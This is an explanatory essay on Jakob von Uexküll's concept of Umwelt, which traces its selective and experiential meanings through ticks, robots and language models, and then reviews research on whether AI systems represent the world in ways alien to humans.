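# Uexküll's Umwelt as a way to think about how AI systems perceive and model the world

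## Uexküll's Umwelt and its two meanings

An Umwelt (German for "environment"; plural Umwelten) is the world as it exists for one organism, made up of what that organism can perceive and act on. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the word this technical sense. In his view, a tick, a dog and a person in the same wood live in different worlds, because each detects different things and does different things with them. Students of animal behaviour and philosophers of mind adopted the idea. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Andy Clark have since extended the word to machines, and the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a proposal about how artificial networks encode the world, is named after the concept.

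Applying the word "Umwelt" to a machine raises two questions that Uexküll seldom separated. One is which features of the world the system picks out, and the other is whether it experiences anything. Evidence that settles one question may not settle the other, and writers who use the word can easily shift between them.

Uexküll came from Estonia and trained as a physiologist. In *Mind After Uexküll*, the philosopher Tim Elmo Feiten (2020) recounts that Uexküll began studying frog nerves in Heidelberg in 1891, then moved on to squid in Naples and sea urchins on the East African coast. In the early 1890s he believed that mechanical principles could explain life. He abandoned this belief partly under the influence of the embryologist Hans Driesch, who had cut a sea urchin embryo in half and obtained two complete animals. Uexküll set out his own view in *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* (1909,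 "Environment and Inner World of Animals"), in a short popular book of 1934 (published in English as *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, 2010), and in *A Theory of Meaning* (1940).

Uexküll rejected Darwinism and wrote a treatise on the state as a biological organism. Its 1933 edition called members of foreign races parasites and praised Hitler. Some commentators hold that these politics run through all his work. Feiten (2022) answers in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that states are not organisms, and that Uexküll's account of nature has no direct bearing on politics for anyone who rejects the comparison.

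### The functional cycle and the tick

An animal's perception world (Merkwelt) is everything it perceives, and its effect world (Wirkwelt) is everything it brings about. Uexküll held that the two form one closed unit, the Umwelt, joined by a loop he called the functional cycle (Funktionskreis). In this cycle, a property of an object stimulates a receptor, and the nervous system turns the stimulus into a sign. The animal projects the sign outwards and perceives it as a feature of the object, which Uexküll called a perception mark. The sign also prompts an impulse to the muscles, and the resulting movement leaves an effect mark on the object. According to Uexküll, the effect mark extinguishes the perception mark, which changes what the animal perceives next.

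His standard example is the female tick. She has no eyes, so after mating she uses her skin's general sensitivity to light to climb to the tip of a twig. She hangs there until a mammal passes. The mammal's skin glands give off butyric acid, and the smell makes her let go and fall. Landing on hair produces a sensation of touch, which displaces the smell and makes her run about. When she reaches a bare patch, its warmth displaces the touch, and she bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed the mammal and climbs back up. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid of the right temperature, so the taste of blood is not part of the tick's world.

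Uexküll granted that a physiologist could describe all this as three reflexes. But it interested him that a mammal's body gives off hundreds of effects and only three of them count for the tick. He thought this poverty useful because an animal with three cues and three responses acts with certainty, which matters more for a tick than a rich world does.

Later research has found that ticks respond to more cues than Uexküll described. Waiting ticks respond to carbon dioxide, many odours, body heat, infrared radiation and vibration, according to *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*, and some ticks crawl towards a host instead of waiting. In *Ixodes ricinus*, one of the species covered in *Current Knowledge on Chemosensory-Related Candidate Molecules Potentially Involved in Tick Olfaction*, smell receptors react to compounds from cattle hair, which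 may let the tick notice a host 10 to 15 metres away. It is also doubtful that ticks drop onto their hosts. *Similar Trajectories in Current Alcohol Consumption and Tick-Borne Diseases* describes common European ticks as holding out their legs and climbing onto whatever touches them, although Gela Preisfeld, a biologist quoted by the University of Wuppertal, still says that they drop and lists butyric acid among their cues. Uexküll's principle survives these findings, since a tick still doesn't perceive most of what surrounds it, but they show that any list of an animal's cues is an empirical claim that better experiments can lengthen.

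An animal's Umwelt differs from its surroundings (Umgebung), which are its environment as an outside observer describes it. Uexküll gives the example of a meadow flower's stem, which the observer sees as one object but which plays a different part in each of four Umwelten. A girl picks it as an ornament, an ant uses it as a path upward, a cicada larva taps it for liquid to build its shelter, and a cow eats it.

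An Umwelt differs from an ecological niche, which consists of the conditions and resources a species depends on, whether or not any member can detect them. Uexküll observed that a spider spins threads too fine for a fly's eye to pick out, so the web is absent from the approaching fly's Umwelt even though it may determine whether the fly lives. The Umwelt also differs from the mind. A person experiences blueness as being in the sky, not in her head, and the nervous activity that produces her Umwelt is not part of it. An Umwelt also includes what an animal can do, as well as what it can sense.

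### A world that the subject constructs

Immanuel Kant had argued in the eighteenth century that space and time are forms that the mind brings to experience. Uexküll wanted to extend this argument to the role of the body and to the experience of other animals. He drew his evidence from physiology. Johannes Müller had shown that light, pressure and electric current all produce a sensation of light when they act on the optic nerve, so the quality of the sensation depends on the nerve and not on the cause. Ernst Heinrich Weber had placed two compass points more than a centimetre apart on the nape of a subject's neck and moved them down the back, keeping the gap constant. The subject felt the points draw together until they seemed to touch one spot. In the 1934 text of *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll concluded from this that a "place" is something the subject gives to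 things. He traced the three dimensions of space to the three semicircular canals of the inner ear, which lie roughly at right angles to one another and register movement. Feiten notes that in a 1913 book Uexküll offered these canals as a correction to Kant, replacing a structure of the soul with a bodily organ.

His argument about time is weaker. Zoologists in Rostock had kept ticks alive without food for eighteen years, though ticks live three to five years in the wild, according to the University of Wuppertal. Uexküll reasoned that no animal could endure an unchanging world for so long. He guessed that the waiting tick was in a sleep-like state in which time stood still for it, and concluded that there can be no time without a living subject. But even if no time passed for the tick, it still passed for the zoologists. Müller's and Weber's results support a more modest claim, that an animal's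 nervous system shapes what it perceives.

Uexküll attacked what he called the machine theory of living things because he thought an Umwelt needs a subject to construct it. Adherents of the theory, he wrote, treat an animal as a set of sensing and acting tools under a control device, and forget the subject who uses them. He presented the dispute as a dialogue about the tick between a physiologist and a biologist. The physiologist finds receptors, nerves and muscles that pass motion along as any machine does, and finds no operator. The biologist replies that living cells pass on stimuli, not motion, and that a stimulus exists only where a subject notices it. A bell's clapper does its work only when someone swings it, and it reacts to heat, acid or current like any other piece of metal, whereas a muscle reacts to all of them in the same way, by contracting. Uexküll inferred that every living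 cell is a machine operator. In 1940 he added that a watchmaker makes the parts of a watch and then assembles them, whereas an animal grows outwards from a germ.

These arguments don't establish their conclusion. A burglar alarm gives the same response whether a thief, a cat or a draught trips it, and nobody infers that it contains a subject. Nor does the way a thing came into being settle what it can do afterwards. Feiten, a sympathetic reader, connects Uexküll's turn against mechanism with neovitalism, the doctrine that life involves something beyond physical mechanism, and with Romantic ideas of nature as a meaningful whole. He warns that both are far from present-day science. But the narrower point still holds that a complete account of an animal's receptors and muscles may leave out what, if anything, the animal experiences.

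### Selection or construction

Feiten bases his distinction between two uses of the word on that point. In the selective sense, which he calls "type 1", an Umwelt is the subset of the surroundings that an organism can detect and affect. A scientist can establish it entirely from the outside, without making any claim about experience. It describes a species as well as an individual, since all bees have much the same eyes. In the experiential sense, or "type 2", an Umwelt is the world of subjective experience that an individual organism constructs for itself.

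Feiten argues that selecting parts of the physical environment cannot produce the world an animal experiences. Physics describes light as waves without colour, so no part of that description contains the colours a bee sees. The bee has to generate them. It also matters whether we are describing a species or an individual, because an individual bee may have experiences but a species, as far as anyone knows, does not.

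Uexküll's words support both readings. He called the Umwelt a "piece cut out" of the surroundings, which suggests selection, and wrote that researchers do not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick, only register that it serves as a cue. But he also invited readers to imagine a bubble around each animal in a meadow, step inside, and watch the meadow change. His translators have interpreted this passage in opposite ways. In the 2010 version the bubble holds the features accessible to the animal, while in the 1957 version, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, it holds perceptions that the animal alone knows, and the world inside it is a "phenomenal world". Feiten explains that Uexküll wavered because he wrote sometimes as a scientist and sometimes as a philosopher of nature, without saying when he switched.

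Feiten thinks only the experiential sense fits Uexküll's project as a whole. Uexküll's attack on the machine theory makes no sense without it, because a machine can also be sensitive to some things and not to others. His debt to Kant also concerns experience. Most later writers have nevertheless used the selective sense, and Feiten objects less to this than to their giving the impression that Uexküll agreed with them.

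Followers of the psychologist James Gibson dispute the need for private worlds. Gibson's term "affordance" means what an environment offers an animal for action, such as a surface to stand on or a gap to walk through. Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero treat the Umwelt as the part of the one physical world that matters to a given animal. Feiten replies that if the physical world contains no meaning, no subset of it can contain any either. Gibson's side has an answer, which Feiten reports. Martin Fultot and Michael Turvey argue that an affordance exists relative to an organism without depending on it, much as a peg fits a socket whether or not anyone has put it in. This explains much of how the physical world could contain meaning but much less about experience, since two things can fit each other while neither feels anything.

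Feiten's case is strong as a reading of Uexküll, but it does not show that the experiential sense is the better tool for research. The tick experiments establish which cues trigger which movements, and their results would have been the same if ticks felt nothing. Feiten accepts this limit in his later essay, where he writes that any account of what another animal's Umwelt is like from within has to go beyond rigorous study into speculation.

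### Ed Yong's usage

The science writer Ed Yong brought the word to a wide public with *An Immense World* (2022), a survey of animal senses. In an interview published as Michigan Public's *The human sensory experience is limited* (2022), he explained that Uexküll meant the sensory environment, the smells, sights, sounds and textures an animal has access to, and not the physical one. A sunflower looks plain yellow to a person, but it has an ultraviolet bullseye at its centre that a bee can see. Yong's definition uses the selective sense of Umwelt but includes only perception, leaving out the effect world.

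Yong starts from a selective definition of Umwelt but uses it to explore the experiential sense, or what such differences are like for the animal. He asks his audience to imagine a bird, a dog and a rattlesnake sharing a dark room with people, each with a "radically different experience" of it. Scallops have up to 200 eyes around the rim of the shell, according to a review in Prospect, but probably see no unified scene. Yong calls this "seeing without scenes", a phrase David Herman quotes in *Animal Worlds after Uexküll*.

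The two meanings of Umwelt have different implications for the octopus. Only about a third of its neurons are in its head, and its arms do much of their work without direction from the brain. Yong suggests it probably has two Umwelten, one of taste and touch in the arms and one of vision in the head. In the selective sense, this means one body contains two partly separate sets of detectors, which anatomists can check. In the experiential sense, it would seem to imply the far larger claim that there are two subjects in one animal.

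Herman complains that Yong discusses species but neglects individual animals with their own histories. Yong explains senses by the evolutionary needs they served, and such explanations apply to groups, which also places most of the book on the selective side of Feiten's test. In an essay excerpted by Organikos (2022), Yong also uses Umwelt as a corrective to nature films whose dramas make animals interesting only where they mirror human violence, sex and companionship. He proposes trying to see through the animals' own eyes.

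### The observer's own Umwelt

Uexküll applied the concept of Umwelt to scientists too. He closed the 1934 book with an astronomer whose telescopes reach the most distant stars, but whose world is still a tiny part of nature, fitted to human capacities. A physicist studying light finds only waves, while a physiologist studying vision finds colours, and Uexküll counted both as equally real. At the end of *A Theory of Meaning* he added that better instruments bring people closer to things without giving them new sense organs. On this view, even atoms and electrons remain marks of human senses and ideas. The surroundings from which a zoologist picks out the tick's Umwelt are therefore the zoologist's own Umwelt. Feiten concludes that human science has no privileged access to a world independent of all minds.

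For the selective meaning of Umwelt, the limit is less strict than Uexküll thought. People cannot normally see ultraviolet, but biologists have found that bees can, and that the flowers show them a bullseye. This does not tell us how the bullseye looks to the bee. Human senses can also bias how people describe another animal's senses from the outside, as Yong suspects has happened with birds that navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. A leading explanation places the magnetic sense in molecules in the birds' eyes. Herman reports that Yong wonders whether this explanation is popular partly because it ties an unfamiliar sense to vision, the sense humans rely on most.

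## Whether a machine can have an Umwelt

Many machines have an Umwelt in the selective sense, and an engineer who knows a machine's sensors and motors can often describe it fully. Whether a machine could have one in the experiential sense is harder to settle. Philosophers and roboticists first debated this question about simple robots, and their arguments apply only partly to language models, whose surroundings consist mostly of text.

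### Elevators, robots and a lawnmower

In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Daniel Dennett (2015) describes a bank of elevators in a skyscraper and uses the word "ontology" for whatever the elevators must tell apart and respond to in order to do their job. An elevator has to distinguish third-floor calls from tenth-floor calls, but it need not distinguish lawyers from couriers. Dennett equates an organism's ontology in this sense with its Umwelt. He calls this an "engineering" concept that has nothing to do with consciousness yet, and he supposes that the Umwelt of a starfish or a worm is more like the elevator's ontology than like the world as people know it.

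Andy Clark, in *Being There* (1997), compared the tick with Herbert, a robot built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s to collect empty drink cans. Herbert wandered the laboratory, avoiding obstacles, until it detected the outline of a table. It then scanned the tabletop for the outline of a can and turned to face the can. Once the wheels had stopped, the arm felt its way forward and closed on it. Clark found the similarity striking because both the tick and the robot rely on a few cues tied to their needs and ignore everything else.

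Soma and Herstad, in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, describe the Umwelt of a robotic lawnmower. They count five perceptual cues. The mower responds to a wire marking the lawn's boundary only when it comes close, and to a second wire, which leads to the charging station, only on the way there or back. It detects everything else on the lawn with a crash sensor, so a chair, a tree and a person's foot are all the same to it, a "crash-object" in their term. Its world contains no objects until it hits one.

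In late summer, apples fall on Roberto's lawn. They don't trigger the crash sensor, so the mower drives over them, its blades jam, and someone has to free it. Like the spider's web in Uexküll's account of the fly, the apples are missing from the mower's Umwelt but can still stop it. Uexküll held that every animal fits its own world equally completely, but Soma and Herstad point out that the mower clearly does not. They also deny that robots are subjects, and they use words such as "perceive" for the mower only as metaphors.

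### A mathematical definition

The mathematicians Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, made the selective sense exact. In their model, the agent's sensor reading depends on the state of the world, and the agent's action may change that state. Either step may involve chance. Two states are equivalent if, for every sequence of actions the agent might perform, both would produce the same sequences of readings with the same probabilities. This sorts the states into classes, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same class. The agent's Umwelt is the set of distinctions these classes allow. A distinction is any set of states for which knowing the world's class is enough to tell whether the world is in that set. With finitely many classes, the distinctions are all the unions of classes, including the empty union. For infinite worlds, Ay and Löhr use a σ-algebra, a collection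 of sets closed under complements and countable unions.

Suppose a world has four states. An agent's sensor reads A in states 1 and 2, and B in states 3 and 4. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or push, which moves the world from state 1 to state 3 but has no effect in the other states.

| Starting state | Reading before pushing | State after pushing | Reading after pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
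| 1 | A | 3 | B |
| 2 | A | 2 | A |
| 3 | B | 3 | B |
| 4 | B | 4 | B |

An agent that could only wait would have two classes, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and so four distinctions. Being able to push splits the first class, which gives the agent three classes, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, and eight distinctions. The agent needs both readings to make this split, because the later reading alone would group state 1 with states 3 and 4. It can't separate state 3 from state 4 by any sequence of waiting and pushing, although an outside observer can tell them apart. Acting therefore lets the agent detect more, which is a precise version of Uexküll's claim that perceiving and acting form one unit.

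An engineer who knows how the world works may credit an agent with distinctions it could never find for itself. Ay and Löhr describe an agent that can only observe. In state X, its sensor reads 0 or 1 at random. The world then moves by chance to a state where the sensor always reads 0 or to one where it always reads 1, and from there to state Y, where the readings stay random. The engineer can distinguish X from Y because they lead to different states, but the agent can't, because starting from either one it gets an endless run of fair coin tosses. Ay and Löhr take the agent's coarser set of distinctions as its Umwelt. They also prove, under certain assumptions of continuity and compactness, that a simpler world containing only those distinctions would give the agent exactly the same readings, so it could never discover that the real world was richer.

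Ay and Löhr's definition differs from Uexküll's in that it treats sensing and acting unequally. A camera that cannot move has an Umwelt, but a motor without sensors does not, because only an outsider can register what the motor does. The definition also covers every distinction the agent could make in principle, including those it never uses or has no reason to use. Ay and Löhr say explicitly that these distinctions imply no conscious experience. But Dennett and Clark both wrote of what a system *needs*, and the mathematics includes no account of what an elevator needs.

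### Emmeche's argument from experience

The best-known case against robot Umwelten comes from the Danish philosopher of biology Claus Emmeche. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, uses the word in the experiential sense throughout. His argument has four premises:

1. An Umwelt is the world as a subject experiences it, so a thing that experiences nothing has no Umwelt.
2. Experience is a real property of some living things. It emerges from their material organisation without any vital force, but physics and chemistry cannot fully account for it. Emmeche calls this position qualitative organicism.
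3. A feedback loop between sensors and motors is not enough to produce experience. If it were, the flywheel governor that steadies a steam engine would have an Umwelt.
4. People have grounds for attributing experience to other animals, which resemble them and whose nervous systems share an evolutionary origin with theirs. Neither ground extends to robots.

Emmeche concludes that a robot's behaviour, however autonomous, is not enough to show that it has an Umwelt, which is a weaker claim than saying that it has none. He doubts that felt qualities can occur in an artefact, partly because he thinks the signs inside a living cell depend on its particular molecules, but he allows that the answer depends on what the artefact is made of and how it is organised.

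Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. They can accept that a flywheel governor experiences nothing and still reject the second premise. Dennett imagines a drone that scans its video for red crosses so that it won't fire on ambulances. It finds them in the digital signal without needing to turn the signal back into coloured pixels on an internal screen. Dennett argues that the brain likewise doesn't render colours in an inner medium, and that the felt qualities Emmeche wants to explain do not exist as philosophers usually conceive of them. He thinks people differ from elevators because they also have expectations about their own reactions. Finding a baby cute, for example, consists of expecting an urge to cuddle it and having that expectation met. On his account, a robot with enough such expectations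 would lack nothing that people have.

Emmeche's second premise asserts that there is something more to experience, so this reply will persuade only those who already doubt that premise. Functionalists have a better answer to the fourth premise. Our shared ancestry with dogs is evidence that they have experiences, but the absence of such ancestry leaves open whether a robot does too.

In *UMWELTS and Artificial Devices*, the engineer Ricardo Gudwin removed the biological terms from Emmeche's definition. He defined an Umwelt as the part of the environment that a system can interface with through its sensors and actuators, given its internal organisation and objectives. He distinguished the Umwelt from the system's internal representation of it, which only some robots have, and concluded that every robot with sensors has an Umwelt. His conclusion is correct for the selective sense. But his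 definition still calls the Umwelt "phenomenal", a word that refers to experience, and his argument doesn't justify using that word.

Emmeche also makes a bolder conjecture that only a system with experiences could move through a changing world as gracefully as the higher animals do. He admits that this may be impossible to verify. He observed at the time that nobody had built a machine that could catch a ball with even a tiny part of a person's grace. If robots come to move as well as the higher animals, anyone who holds the conjecture will have to give it up or accept that the robots have experiences.

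### Whether signs mean anything to a robot

In *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (2001), the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke and the roboticist Noel Sharkey base the objection on meaning. They discuss a robot that follows the calling song of a male cricket. A female cricket follows the song in order to mate, and nobody thinks the robot does. Their premise is that a sign means something to a system only if it serves a task of the system's own. An organism has such a task because it builds itself from a single living cell and must maintain itself or die. A robot starts as parts and a program, and even when it learns, a designer decides what it should learn and judges whether it has succeeded. On this view, the song has meaning for the cricket but not for the robot, whose response is meaningful only to the people watching.

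Ziemke and Sharkey borrow part of this from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living things "autopoietic", or self-producing. Unlike a factory that makes cars, a cell makes more of itself. Ziemke and Sharkey conclude that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside, because an organism has autonomy from the beginning and development only preserves it.

They also concede that robots that learn weaken several of Uexküll's reasons for separating machines from living things. Uexküll had said that machines follow fixed human rules, have no history that shapes their reactions, and are assembled from finished parts instead of growing outwards. Robots that learn do have such a history. Their internal signals are often unreadable even to the people who built them, and some control systems divide themselves into specialised parts during training without a designer's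 plan.

A functionalist can also argue that the cricket did not choose to want a mate any more than the robot chose to follow the song. Gudwin notes that natural selection encoded the objectives of organisms, while designers supply those of machines. Some machines also respond to their own condition. In the late 1940s the neurologist W. Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises" that moved on wheels and steered by light. When their batteries ran low, their response to light changed so that they moved toward the lamp in their hutch, where they could recharge.

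Ziemke and Sharkey could answer that a robot tortoise that recharges itself still doesn't make or repair its own parts. That difference is real but seems to be one of degree, and they don't show why meaning should require self-production. Their argument is stronger against loose claims about what a machine needs. When the mower Roberto jams on an apple, the failure matters to the owner, who wanted the grass cut. But the mower can still distinguish a boundary wire from open lawn, so the objection doesn't rule out an Umwelt in the selective sense. Even a complete theory of whose purposes a sign serves would not establish whether a machine feels anything.

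### Language models and their tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of integers, each of which stands for a token, a word or piece of a word. It produces one token at a time, and each new token is added to the sequence the model receives at the next step. For a model that handles only text, tokens are therefore the only cues and the only effects. This is an unusual functional cycle, because the model's earlier tokens remain in the sequence, whereas in Uexküll's cycle the effect extinguishes the cue that prompted it.

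Ay and Löhr's definition can be applied to such a model. A message typed in anger and the same message typed calmly arrive as identical tokens. So does the same question about a drug from a nurse or a schoolchild. But the model can reply by asking who wants to know, and the nurse and the schoolchild will probably answer differently. Like the push in the four-state world, this question separates two cases that looked the same.

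Tokens also help to explain why language models have often struggled to count letters, a task that is easy for a child. A person who reads "strawberry" sees ten letters. A model may receive two or three integers, and it cannot read the two r's in "berry" from the integer for that token. It must have learned the spelling indirectly, from text in which people spell words out or discuss their spelling. Writing the word one letter at a time usually makes the task easier, because the model then receives each letter as a separate token.

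The model's Umwelt, as Ay and Löhr define it, includes the letters, because different spellings produce different tokens and so the distinction is available in principle. Ay and Löhr deliberately leave aside whether a particular model uses that distinction, which can only be settled by looking inside the model.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this for a related skill. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a new line should start in text of fixed width. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only tokens, with no direct information about how wide the lines are or how many characters a token has. The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model was predicting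 the breaks in the right places with high probability, whatever the width.

They then traced how it did so. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to estimate how many characters the current line already has, and it estimates the permitted width from earlier lines. It compares the two to find how much room is left, then compares that with the length of the word it is about to produce. A linear formula applied to the model's internal activity after its first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). To check that the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the part of its activity that encoded one count with the activity typical of another, and the model's line-breaking changed accordingly. They also found that certain strings of characters disrupted the count, an effect they compare to visual illusions.

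The experiment is good evidence that a model can infer a feature of its surroundings that it never receives directly. A list of a system's cues may therefore greatly understate what the system distinguishes. It is less clear why models handle line lengths better than letters. Practice is one likely reason, since text with fixed line widths is common in training data, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models learn to break lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to openly available models and reports that size alone does not determine a model's skill at the task. These results are not evidence about whether Claude 3.5 Haiku experiences a line as long or short.

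The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles treats cognition as something that living things and computational media share in *Bacteria to AI* (2025), and she has discussed what an Umwelt for an AI system would be. Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs are more skeptical in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023). They argue that language models reproduce patterns of human language use, which already reflect people's experience and common sense, so the models can produce sensible text without understanding or feeling anything.

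These positions conflict less than they appear to. A system that reproduces patterns must distinguish them, so it has an Umwelt in the selective sense. But Durt, Froese and Fuchs are right that it is an unusual one. A tick's cues come from a mammal that gives off butyric acid whether or not anything smells it. Most of a language model's cues are words that people chose because something in their own Umwelten seemed worth mentioning. What the model can distinguish about apples therefore depends heavily on what people have written about them. A model's fluent talk about experience is also weaker evidence that it has any, because it learned from people's descriptions of their own experiences.

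### Tools and bodies

Tools make a model less dependent on human writing. A model that can run a short program to count the r's in "strawberry" gets a number nobody had to write down. A model connected to a thermometer or a camera can respond to a room nobody has described. In Ay and Löhr's terms, each new sensor or action may split a class of states that the model previously could not tell apart.

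Language models can also control bodies, real or simulated. If the body is a simulated humanoid, Emmeche would call the system situated, because it acts in an environment that responds to it, but not embodied, because the environment is virtual.

An animal's sense organs grow with it, so a biologist can describe a tick's Umwelt without asking what equipment is attached to it. But the same language model can be used to answer letters or to control a humanoid robot, with different cues and effects in each case. In the selective sense, then, the Umwelt belongs to the whole system of model, tools and body, and it changes whenever an engineer connects or removes a part. Ziemke and Sharkey's objection applies to the humanoid as much as to their cricket robot. If the humanoid drops a cup, it fails at a task someone else set but loses nothing it needs to keep itself going.

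## The argument that AI systems represent the world in alien ways

A representation is the internal state by which a brain or network encodes something, such as the pattern of activity that an image produces. The argument that AI representations are alien has four steps:

1. A system's sensors, actions, goals and training determine what it represents.
2. AI systems differ from people in all of these.
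3. So their representations differ from human ones.
4. So human concepts, and goals stated in terms of them, may not carry over to AI systems.

Step 1 extends the selective sense of Umwelt from animals to anything that learns. The argument does not depend on whether an AI system experiences anything.

Step 3 does not strictly follow, because different starting points can lead to the same result. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) points out that light-sensitive cells evolved several times independently. It adds that echoes, vision, touch and whiskers carry very different information, yet all of them can reveal an obstacle.

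Step 4 requires more than a difference in representation. Celsius and Fahrenheit encode the same temperature as different numbers, but a short formula converts one to the other. Human concepts would fail to carry over only if no translation were both reliable and reasonably short.

"Alien" can mean three separate things. A system has alien perception if it detects features that people miss or fails to detect features that people rely on. It has alien concepts if it groups things in ways that have no workable translation into human terms. It has alien goals if it pursues ends that people would not share. A bee sees ultraviolet, but a biologist can still explain in plain English which flowers it will visit. A swindler shares nearly all of his victim's concepts but has very different goals.

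### Evidence from vision

For several years, the standard example of alien machine perception was image networks' reliance on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which an object's shape conflicted with its texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

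Training explained much of this difference. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The same type of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes a more successful approach, which imitates how human sight matures. The training images began blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, as they would look to a newborn, and gradually improved to adult quality. An ordinary network chose shape 34% of the time. A version tuned for shape reached 90%, which is within the human range. A version tuned for accuracy reached 70% and recognised objects slightly better than the ordinary network. Contrast mattered most. Maturing contrast alone raised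 the figure to 73%, compared with 41% for maturing sharpness alone.

The original test may also have exaggerated the problem. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that the test's images spread the misleading texture over the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They removed one kind of information at a time instead. Without texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and a more modern network kept 65%. So the older networks differed from people mainly in how much they depended on local shape.

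These studies support step 1 because changing the training changed what the networks relied on. They also show that a particular difference can shrink when researchers train networks to reduce it.

Metamers, stimuli that differ physically but that a system processes as the same, provide stronger evidence of alien perception. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing a natural image. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The network classified the result as it had classified the original. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should have recognised the object too, but they often could not.

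People could often recognise metamers made from early stages, but for the latest stages their answers were close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words gave a similar result. Training without category labels did not solve the problem. Neither did training on repainted photographs, so texture bias was not the cause. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause errors, made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as natural images.

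This method can expose differences that nobody thought to look for. But when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks tended not to recognise them either. Much of the strangeness is therefore specific to individual networks rather than shared among them.

### Evidence from concepts

Researchers can use language models to test how much of a human concept can be learned from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features that people had already rated. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each model and feature, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which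 they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Model agreed about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Emotional arousal, size, concreteness | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, touch, hearing | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Actions of the hand, foot or torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and motor matches. It improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. These results fit the idea that a new sense brings a model's concepts closer to human ones, but the paired models differed in more than their access to images.

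These models are now old, and the study measured their answers, not their internal states. The instructions for arousal, for example, asked how arousing "human beings think" each word is. A model could answer well by having learned what people report, whatever concepts it used. Qiu (2025) offers evidence about internal states, reporting that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from language prediction alone and corresponds closely to activity in the human brain.

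### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The main rival to the alien view is universality, the claim that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representations of reality. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version. It compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, and argues that models trained on either will increasingly recover the reality that produces both.

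"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model that must perform more tasks has fewer options. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

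They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Its best solution assigns two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + a constant,

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. The similarity is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. A vision model and a language model will then arrive at the same similarities. Real data breaks this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No sentence captures everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech."

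To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues measured representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar. (This is different from AI alignment, which concerns an AI's goals and conduct.) They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and calculated the proportion of the ten that matched. The score is the average of these proportions. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect and chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment or major differences.

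Some newer evidence comes from outside language and vision. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models that predict how atoms interact organise atomic environments in similar ways, despite differences in design and data. But all seven are built for the same task, so this is a weaker test than comparing models of pictures with models of text.

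Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenged the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. They estimated the size of this effect by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were near neighbours.

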